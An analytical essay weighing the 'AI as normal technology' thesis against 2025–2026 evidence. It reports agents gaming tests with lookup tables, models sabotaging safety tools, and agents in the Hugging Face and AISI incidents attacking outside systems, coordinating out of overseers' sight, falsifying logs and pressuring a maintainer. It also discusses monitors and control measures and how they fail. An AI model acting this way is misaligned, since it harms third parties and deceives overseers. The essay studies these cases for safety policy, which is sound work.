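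One of the rare exploits damages the testing argument more than the average result supports it. An agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. It first produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Later it produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The software managing the search kept the version with the higher visible score, so it discarded the real compiler. Narayanan and Kapoor expect performance in early jobs to filter out bad systems, but when a system can game the measure of performance, that filter can favour systems that do so.

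Longer jobs make this worse. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so many large programs turned out fine. But a company that moves an agent from small projects to large ones would be relying on a record that becomes less informative as the projects grow. Adding better tests did not reliably help. Visible tests of combined features cut the gap for the database from 35 points to 9 but widened it for the compiler by 25 points.

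Developers can also try to correct the behaviour in training, with mixed results. Rogero describes work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in which a monitor read a model's chain of thought. When training penalised the model for what the monitor found, the model could learn to keep hacking without writing about it. Anthropic found that after reward hacking had caused bad behaviour, training on human feedback removed that behaviour in casual chats but not in more complex tasks. A stranger method, inoculation prompting, did better. Developers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable, so that when it hacks it is following instructions. Researchers do not yet understand well why this works, and they have found gaps in it.

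### Tests that the model recognises

The falling rates are reliable evidence only if a model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, has made that assumption harder to defend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

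Suppose a model would misbehave in 40 percent of the scenarios it believed were real, and never when it suspected a test. If it never suspected a test, its chance of behaving well in all 20 of 20 scenarios would be 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. If it suspected a test in 96 percent of scenarios, it would misbehave in only 1.6 percent overall, and its chance of behaving well in all 20 would be 0.984²⁰, or about 72 percent. Testers would then need 25 times as many scenarios to see the same number of failures on average.

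This is a bad case, and nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 is like that. A model can consider that something might be a test and still not believe it is one, and a well-behaved model might raise the possibility and then act as it would have anyway. But a model can recognise a test without writing anything down.

The direct evidence is mildly reassuring. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes an experiment from Anthropic's report on that model. Researchers suppressed the model's internal representations associated with evaluation awareness. Some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, rose modestly, while results on other tests changed little. So most of the model's good conduct did not depend on suspecting a test. Even the modest rise may have an innocent explanation, since checking whether a request is a test may help the model spot people who are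 trying to misuse it. But Opus 4.6 is several versions old, and the result may not hold for models that suspect tests nearly all the time.

Recognising a test does not always improve behaviour, either. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested has a reason to behave, but it may respond to a suspected test of skill by just looking for the answer. Jain describes an agent that had to fix a 2019 bug in a program called jq. It couldn't reproduce the bug because the machine had a newer copy of jq, so it concluded that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the fix.

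A third possibility is that the model treats the people in the test as unreal. AISI (2026) reports that in July 2026, during one of its cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the evaluation, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

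Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that decides on bad grounds that it is being tested could make the same mistake in a real job and behave just as badly.

Newer models behaved better in this situation, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of the evaluation. The fall from 39 to 3.1 percent in the sandbox could likewise reflect improved training, more awareness of being tested, or both. Help Net Security reports that suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes the model's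 real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Even under these conditions, a passed test shows that the model can tell what the testers want and can do it, which is good evidence that it is not the literal-minded robot. Passing also rules out a model that misbehaves whenever it gets the chance, whether or not it thinks it is being watched. But it provides much less evidence about a model that behaves differently when it thinks nobody is checking, which is the kind of model the reply to the incoherence argument is about.

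METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring, because a company that can catch crude cheating would probably also catch something worse. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment.

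A sceptic may find this unfair, because both good and bad behaviour seem to count as grounds for concern. METR answers that ordinary tests before release cannot settle the matter and that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems, so it is at least clear what evidence would help. Real use also provides evidence, since a coding agent working on somebody's actual project has less reason to suspect a test. Transluce's sessions are valuable for that reason, although their rates are rough and do not allow fair comparisons between models.

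### Why customers keep using them

The testing argument depends on customers wanting to get rid of a system once they discover it breaks the rules. Jain's figures suggest why many don't. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Opus 4.6 at its highest setting lost only 0.3 points when it could not look up known fixes, while Opus 4.8 lost 9.1. But even without this shortcut, Opus 4.8 scored higher, with 82.0 percent against 76.1 for Opus 4.6, so a customer who wanted working software would have had good reason to upgrade to the model that took more shortcuts.

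The audit of SWE-bench Pro suggests the same thing. If 63 percent of Opus 4.8 Max's successes used a retrieved fix, then retrieval accounted for about 55 of its 87 points. Without access to the fixes, its score fell by only 14 points. So it could apparently have solved about three quarters of the problems it looked up without help. The estimate is crude, but it is consistent with the model taking shortcuts more out of convenience than need.

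Suppose an agent saves a customer $50 of labour in each session and does something seriously wrong in 2 percent of sessions. The agent is worth using unless the average serious failure costs more than $2,500 (50/0.02). A serious failure on a small company's website often costs less than that, so the company may complain, check the agent's work more carefully and keep using it.

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this and keep most of their position. By the same calculation, if a serious failure costs $10 million, the agent is worth using only if it saves $200,000 a session, so a sensible hospital or power company would not use it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call for regulating new dangerous uses, as authorities did with trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Their prediction of slow adoption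 applies most strongly to high-consequence work, so it is not refuted by coding agents that cheat and stay on the market.

They do refute the simpler version, in which a system that misbehaves in a minor role never gets a larger one. Customers care whether a system's usefulness outweighs its faults, and a more capable system can be useful enough to outweigh more of them. A flawed model can therefore keep getting bigger jobs as long as its usefulness grows faster than the damage its owner can see.

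The owner may see only part of the damage, because an agent that oversells misreports its own work, and a busy customer relies heavily on that report. Asking the agent does not solve this. In AISI's cyber tests, models did not consistently admit to cheating when researchers asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. A second AI can check the first, but Zhong and colleagues found that such monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on simple problems and only 42 to 65 percent on larger software projects, which are closer to the work a customer would hand over next.

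## Whether knowing exploitation stays petty or can become dangerous

Customers who keep using an agent that cheats are assuming that its cheating will stay minor. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly predicted in April 2025 that agents exploiting a crude objective in the real world would be more ineffective than dangerous. Two months later METR, which had caught o3 tampering with its scores, called this cheating relatively benign. Both judgements fitted the evidence at the time, because an agent that fakes its result on a programming test mostly wastes money.

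Cheating could become dangerous in two ways. Training that rewards it might give a model bad habits that spread to other work. Or the model might keep pursuing only its score, and do more damage in the process as it became more capable. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports a similar warning, but also says that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less on complex tasks. Anthropic has run experiments on both possibilities. In July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during tests.

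### From cheating on code to sabotage

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment on whether learning to cheat changes how a model behaves in other situations. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks where such tricks worked. The tasks came from Anthropic's training for its commercial models. Nobody trained the model to deceive people or damage their work.

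According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers asked the model to help write code for their safety study, and it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, probably to avoid detection. The model's programming score had never depended on that tool, so the sabotage had apparently spread from its cheating on programming tasks.

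A likely explanation is that human writing mostly presents cheating as something dishonest people do, so a model rewarded for cheating may also take on their other traits. If so, language models learn what cheats are like from human text, along with the good values Heylighen argued they absorb.

The remedies fit this explanation. Strict instructions not to hack made sabotage and lying more likely, according to The Decoder's headline. Giving the model permission to hack during training (inoculation prompting) had the opposite effect. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* reports that it almost completely removed the blatant misalignment, and that Anthropic already uses it to train Claude. Permission doesn't stop a model from cheating, but it seems to keep the model from treating cheating as a sign that other rules don't matter.

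The set-up was artificial, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks they knew were exploitable. Anthropic did not consider these models dangerous, since standard safety tests could still detect their behaviour, but it thought this might change as models became more capable.

### A model trained to seek reward

In August 2026, some of the same researchers reported a larger experiment in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's real training environments, all of which they knew a model could exploit, and called the result Hacker-Opus. They regard the setup as a plausible stand-in for an ordinary training run at a company that had put little effort into preventing reward hacking.

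They then put it through simulated hacking exercises. In one, they told Hacker-Opus that it had access to the real internet and must not attack anything outside the exercise. It described an outside organisation's systems as real, then attacked them. In another, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, but had stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the site appeared real and attacked it to get the answer key. Elsewhere it gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

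A version of the model from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. That comparison is the most informative part of the study because the two versions differed only in training. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind the real incidents of that summer.

Hacker-Opus's misbehaviour was also narrow. The model appeared aligned when a test had no clear grader or offered no reward for misbehaving. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research, or sought reward beyond its task. The 2025 model did sabotage research, so it is evidently hard to predict how a habit of cheating will generalise.

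The delivery robot that stole only when unwatched could pass any test in which it was watched. Hacker-Opus could similarly pass many alignment tests, presumably because they offered no score to win. One of the researchers wrote that it was very hard to tell from normal tests that the model was misaligned at all, and thought auditors would need new techniques, such as examining a model's internal workings.

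OpenAI distinguishes between reward-seeking models that value a grader's approval for its own sake and those that seek approval to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence. Hacker-Opus looks like the first kind, so its aims end with the task. But a capable model can still do a great deal of damage during one task.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to get a secret code. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and within days some of them had broken into the real Hugging Face.

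OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. The first accounts described it as an attempt by the agents to get the answers to their test. Buie-Moltz (2026), in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, wrote that a model had reached the open internet and "tried to get the answers". Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) described a plan "intended to steal the answers". A few days later, Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported growing pressure on the company to explain how the attack had happened.

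OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

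ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its exercises are impossible because the program cannot be broken into through the permitted flaw. Agents given impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another on an internal system. Within hours, they worked out how to calculate the secret codes without doing the exercises.

The agents had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would review the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had not used the permitted flaw. They spent days trying to fool this grader, and attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how it worked. As far as the investigators could establish, OpenAI was not using such a grader, so any agent could have got full marks by submitting its calculated code.

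Wijk and colleagues had an AI tool sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the exercise, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
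| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The tool classified about 60 percent of the agents as mainly trying to understand the grader, and about 30 percent as mainly trying to find solutions or earlier attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. If the classifications are roughly right, the first accounts described a real motive but left out the more common one.

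The agents understood what OpenAI wanted, although they were wrong about the grader. The instructions made clear that they should use only the permitted flaw. In a sample of transcripts, the investigators found that agents often acknowledged that their behaviour was unintended. They found no case where an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of the exercise. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

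A few agents did hold back. One refused to take part in what it called malicious activity. Another kept using stolen login details but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to some data, and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get access). Such objections rarely made much difference. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that even considered alerting a human, and none did.

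Some of the behaviour was hard to explain as reward-seeking. Unlike Hacker-Opus, which pursued its own score on its own task, these agents sometimes ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the result. One researcher suggested that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, and that they may have treated requests on the board as instructions.

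The number of agents made rare behaviour likely. Suppose only one agent in 5,000 would discover on its own a way to communicate. Among 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9998²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. After that, the others need only find the board. Of the 533 agents active on it while the attack was spreading, over 90 percent quickly joined in. Testing agents singly would measure the one-in-5,000 rate but could easily miss what happens when one agent's discovery reaches the rest.

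The investigation also had limits. It lasted six days, OpenAI set its scope, and the company could redact confidential information. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had joined the attack, to read them. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have caught them. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent had also falsified part of the record of its own actions. The falsifications they found were all small tests, aimed more at fooling the automated grader than at fooling people.

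The incident counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, though the prediction was not entirely wrong. The agents were very ineffective. Hundreds of them worked for days on an unnecessary problem, and they learned nothing useful about the grader from the attack. But they still broke into a company that had nothing to do with the test. An agent can be bad at achieving its objective and still be dangerous to other people, so ineffectiveness is a weak safeguard. However, the prediction was about agents trained on a single objective, and OpenAI's agents were general-purpose models.

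### The attack on a software project

Mythos 5's attack on a real software project came later the same month, during a test at the UK AI Security Institute. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge across seven models, with internet access open and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run.

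Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the actions by Mythos 5 came from nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent. That rate probably overstates how often the model would start such an attack unaided, because one agent left accounts and instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

In the worst run, when somebody publicly questioned the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered switching to a new identity. A human reviewer refused to approve the code. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, describes the model's conduct as "severe overreach and dishonesty".

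Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it may have believed they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this in simulations that resumed the attack just before the model submitted its code. They edited the model's summary of its own progress, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it still attacked in every sample.

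When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 4 to 30 percent. The explicit ban stopped most of the attacks, which 16 pieces of evidence about harm had not done.

Mythos 5 was an extreme case, but six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two Opus models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. A question can also prompt a model to think about something it had ignored. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm, so much of this may have been carelessness rather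 than a knowing choice.

The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated suggest that carelessness doesn't fully explain its behavior. For instance, it often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was simulated, and saw none that the maintainer was real. A model that was merely confused would presumably make some mistakes in both directions.

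Anthropic found the same bias when it investigated four other incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises. In the most serious, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used login details that one of them had leaked to enter a security company's database. The prompt had stated that there was no internet access, but because of a configuration error, there was. When Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the task, they were much more likely to recognise that it came from a real system.

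These cases suggest a kind of error that the misunderstanding objection does not cover. Mythos 5 apparently understood that people do not want attacks on strangers, since it usually said so when asked. But it misjudged whether the strangers were real, always in a way that let it continue. Better general understanding may not remove this kind of error, because the model could already interpret the evidence correctly when it had nothing to gain from misreading it.

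### Blaming the set-up

Many people drew a less alarming lesson from the summer's incidents. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) denied that the Hugging Face breach showed AI going rogue and blamed "self-serving hype" that "steers regulators toward the wrong fixes". On this reading, a company switched off its models' safeguards, told them to hack something, and failed to contain them.

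Each part of that description has support. *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the models had "reduced cyber refusals", meaning they were less inclined than usual to turn down hacking requests. The exercises asked them to exploit software. On containment, *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI "mistakenly relied on a static, context-poor assessment of the model's intent". Alabi thinks a company should reassess a long-running task whenever the agent acquires new capabilities.

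Wijk and colleagues reconstructed a timeline that is even less flattering to OpenAI. Agents were already using the same internal system to leave each other messages in June. On 4 July their activity caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some tests and moved to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages. It approved a restart on 7 July, and agents were communicating again the next day.

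The British institute also accepted part of the blame, writing that, to some degree, "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour". Errors in some of its prompts had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told it to avoid deceiving people, because this had not seemed necessary.

The set-up explains why the incidents happened in hacking tests and not in customer service, why agents could reach the outside world, and why so many looked for forbidden routes. It also supports Anthropic's reassuring prediction that the misbehaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, "where Claude is not being instructed to conduct a cyberattack". Anthropic also says that its products have extra safeguards that the tests lacked.

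It explains much less about why the agents continued after recognising that the attack was out of scope. Models behaved very differently in the same conditions. In Anthropic's simulation of a broken exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Hacker-Opus attacked outsiders, while the version from before its training on exploitable tasks never did. Impossible tasks don't fully explain the attacks either, since the British institute found that in some runs the agent attacked real targets even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

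Anthropic abandoned a version of the deflationary reading. On 30 July it had called its first three incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude kept saying it was in a simulation. After more thorough analysis, it concluded that the reasoning was biased, and that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It still maintains that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet.

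The two readings mostly explain different things. Poor containment explains how the agents were able to do harm, and training that rewarded cheating plausibly explains why they were willing to. Fixing the containment would be well worth doing, but it could leave the agents just as willing to do harm.

These systems did misbehave early, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model that OpenAI never intended to sell. But the early stage was not as harmless as the testing argument assumes, because properly testing an AI's ability to hack means giving it some of the freedom that a real hacker would have.

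### How far these events are from catastrophe

Neither attack came close to a catastrophe. The British institute found no resulting real-world harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face reached private records and software, which is serious for the company and its customers. But the agent that had directed much of the board's other work seems to have stopped pursuing the attack when other agents found no connection between those systems and its exercise. A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

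Like the paperclip maximizer, the agents collected login details, computing resources and control over other systems because these might be useful for almost anything they tried next, as instrumental convergence predicts. But the maximizer would resist being shut down, whereas agents on the board volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs and pressed others to do the same.

The agents the investigators describe also had small aims, since each was trying to pass a test or help others pass. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its own four incidents. A takeover of the kind Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared would need an AI that has an aim lasting beyond its task and can defend itself against people trying to stop it. Qi and colleagues looked for signs of longer-lasting aims in Hacker-Opus and found none.

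Short-lived agents can nevertheless keep a project going without any one of them needing a long-term goal. The agent that started the message board wrote up its findings for a newcomer that had the same exercise and a much larger budget, and the newcomer then directed hundreds of others. After 13 July, a new wave of agents rediscovered the board and adopted techniques that earlier agents had left there.

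METR's description of the cheating in 2025 as relatively benign was reasonable for a model that altered its own test scores, but it does not fit agents that attack outsiders. In a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". There is some evidence that such incidents have been rare so far. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts from its tests and training, examined the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found only the four incidents it already knew about. However, its tests before release had not shown that Mythos 5 was capable of misalignment this severe.

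## Whether human control and outside defences make misalignment a minor worry

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that some models knowingly act against their users and still think a catastrophe unlikely, because most of their case for safety would also apply to a machine that understood perfectly what people wanted and ignored it. They argue that people can limit what an AI system can do and protect the things it might attack, whatever its motives.

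### Control without trusting the model

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the usual fear as having two steps. Growing capabilities give AI systems more power, and more power leads to a loss of human control. People who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they work on alignment, hoping that a very powerful system will at least have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep capable systems from acquiring much power.

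Narayanan and Kapoor favour methods of control that fall between having a person approve every action and leaving safety decisions to the model. They expect a person who must approve everything to start approving actions without checking them, or to lose out to a competitor with less careful methods. They think leaving safety decisions to the model has a very limited role too. Most of the methods they favour come from older kinds of engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets access only to what its job requires. A circuit breaker stops operations automatically when a measurement crosses a safety limit. Companies can also make an agent's actions reversible, or have a simpler and more reliable AI oversee a more capable one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this sort of supervision to become a growing share of human work, much as factory workers went from manual labour to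 minding machines.

"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that building a "galaxy brain" and trying to keep it in a box would be terrifying. It argues that control is "much more tractable" because it does not expect AI to become meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. In particular, it predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Anyone who doubts those predictions should also have less confidence in control.

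The case for defences outside the model starts with misuse. A criminal who wants to deceive an employee can ask a model for a persuasive email, and the model cannot distinguish this request from one for a marketing email. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training therefore do more good than a model that refuses to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor say the same defences will also protect against misaligned AI. This is plausible, because a well-secured database keeps out both thieves and AI agents looking for an answer key.

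However, part of the reasoning applies only to misuse. The model that writes a fraudulent email lacks the information that would reveal the harm, so better motives would not prevent it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had that information and often acknowledged that their behaviour was unintended, so better motives could have stopped them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on "defense in depth", meaning several layers of protection. Suppose three defences each stop 90 percent of attacks. If they fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if 5 percent of attacks use a method that defeats all three, about one attack in 20 will succeed, even though each defence could still stop 90 percent when tested separately. A clever attacker looks for such methods, so the value of extra layers depends heavily on how clever the attacker is.

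### Speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that the uncertainty comes mainly from limited knowledge rather than from the unpredictability of events. One of their examples is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers estimated in early 2025 had about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Without intervention, the true chance was either 0 or 100 percent, and the estimate reflected the limits of the astronomers' measurements. Further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider nuclear war speculative in this sense. When an analyst puts its risk in the next decade at 10 percent, the number mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and more observation would not remove much of the uncertainty.

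"AI as Normal Technology" puts the paperclip maximizer in the same category as the asteroid, because the argument for it rests on assumptions that research could test. The paper still calls for government action, including more funding for research on risks and more monitoring of how people use AI and how it fails. But it rejects the common method of multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by how bad it would be. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor known rules to work from, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

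Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if their own assumptions proved wrong. Examples include early warning systems, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Open AI models are a less clear case because they would spread defensive tools widely, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit that promoting them might make a superintelligence harder to control.

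Research since April 2025 has shown that capable models sometimes knowingly act against their developers' wishes. The risk is still speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, but it now depends on fewer untested assumptions.

### The reply from the authors of AI 2027

The best-known opponents of the normal technology view belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. They wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario that also came out in April 2025. They expect AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, in a loop that produces systems far beyond the limits Narayanan and Kapoor assume. They set out their objections later in 2025 in the group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

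Narayanan and Kapoor take much of their evidence on slow adoption from cautious institutions such as hospitals. One objection from their opponents is that the most aggressive adopters matter most in setting the pace. These opponents cite a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Much of this use happened without any institution deciding to allow it.

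These figures count how many people use AI, not how much power they give it. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for mistakes in a treatment plan still chooses the treatment. The figures are therefore better evidence against slow adoption than against human control. The AI Futures Project makes a stronger point, which is that the adopters who matter most in its scenario are the AI companies themselves, governments and the military. AI companies can use their newest models internally with little regulation, and Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis.

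In an appendix, the AI Futures Project quotes the testing argument and responds with one example. In 2025 the social media site X updated Grok, its built-in chatbot, with an instruction to avoid political correctness. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took Grok down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

The case shows that a large company may release a system without testing it for an obvious failure. It only partly answers the testing argument, because the failure was public at once and the company withdrew the chatbot. The AI Futures Project never discusses the robot sent to fetch paperclips. To answer that example, it would need to describe an owner who keeps a robot that steals, or a robot that steals only when nobody can see. Grok's quick return is somewhat like an owner keeping such a robot, though Grok was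 answering questions and had no access to anything as consequential as the systems in the paperclip story.

The two sides agree that control is useful for weak AI systems. The AI Futures Project calls it invaluable while AI is close to human level, because it gives people time to find something better. In one version of the group's scenario, even a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. But the group expects control to fail against a much stronger AI, and explains why with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who says that a good password will probably protect you from an ordinary hacker but nothing will protect you from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency.

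Intelligence agencies use more than computer security against such enemies. The CIA presumably has excellent security, but it still has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies. The AI Futures Project compares alignment to making sure that your own agents are loyal. Ordinary computer security can mostly skip this step, because software such as a spam filter doesn't work against its owner on purpose.

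This is a serious problem for any plan in which AI systems guard other AI systems. If the guards are also misaligned, the balance between attack and defence matters very little. In the worst branch of *AI 2027*, the United States and China set misaligned AIs against each other, and the two AIs make a deal. The Mossad comparison proves less about control in general, since it assumes that an advanced AI would be to humanity what Mossad is to one person with a password. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that the gap will become so large and expect something more like a contest between rival agencies, in which both sides have capable AI.

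### Whether it is safe to wait for research

The AI Futures Project also rejects the category of speculative risk as incoherent. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Someone who knew the future would put the chance of either nuclear war or misalignment at 0 or 100 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI will erode social trust, though nobody has a precise model of that.

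These examples show that the boundary is blurred, but the distinction is still useful because research can settle some questions much better than others. More telescope time settled whether YR4 was a threat, but no amount of observation could settle whether a war will break out when that depends on decisions nobody has made yet.

The more important charge is that setting speculative risks aside is unsafe. Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly tell governments to do this, but the AI Futures Project reads them that way and compares their attitude to early views of COVID-19. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. "Growthers" extrapolated from the virus's rapid spread, while "base-raters" thought the worst outcomes unlikely because the world usually does not change quickly. Predicting a pandemic still required some unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread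 as easily outside China as in Wuhan, and governments that waited for proof would have acted too late.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that COVID-19 is one favourable example, and that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, proved unfounded. It objects only to the idea that very uncertain people should "act as if" they were certain they were safe.

A rough calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a danger is real, that it would do 1,000 units of damage, and that a reliable precaution costs 10 units. Taking the precaution now costs 10, and never taking it costs 20 on average. Someone who waits for research, and pays for the precaution only if the danger turns out to be real, pays an average of 0.2 if the answer arrives in time and 20 if it arrives too late. If *q* is the chance of a timely answer, the average cost of waiting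 is

0.2*q* + 20(1 − *q*) = 20 − 19.8*q*.

This is below 10 only when *q* is above about 51 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the invented 2 percent, and different figures would move the threshold. But whatever the figures, waiting is a good policy only if the research is likely to finish in time. The astronomers had years to take more measurements because they knew that YR4 could not hit the Earth before 2032, but nobody has a comparable date for AI.

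### What both camps agreed on in November 2025

In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers behind ImpossibleBench, wrote the first draft. The essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where Carlini, Kapoor and one *AI 2027* author looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

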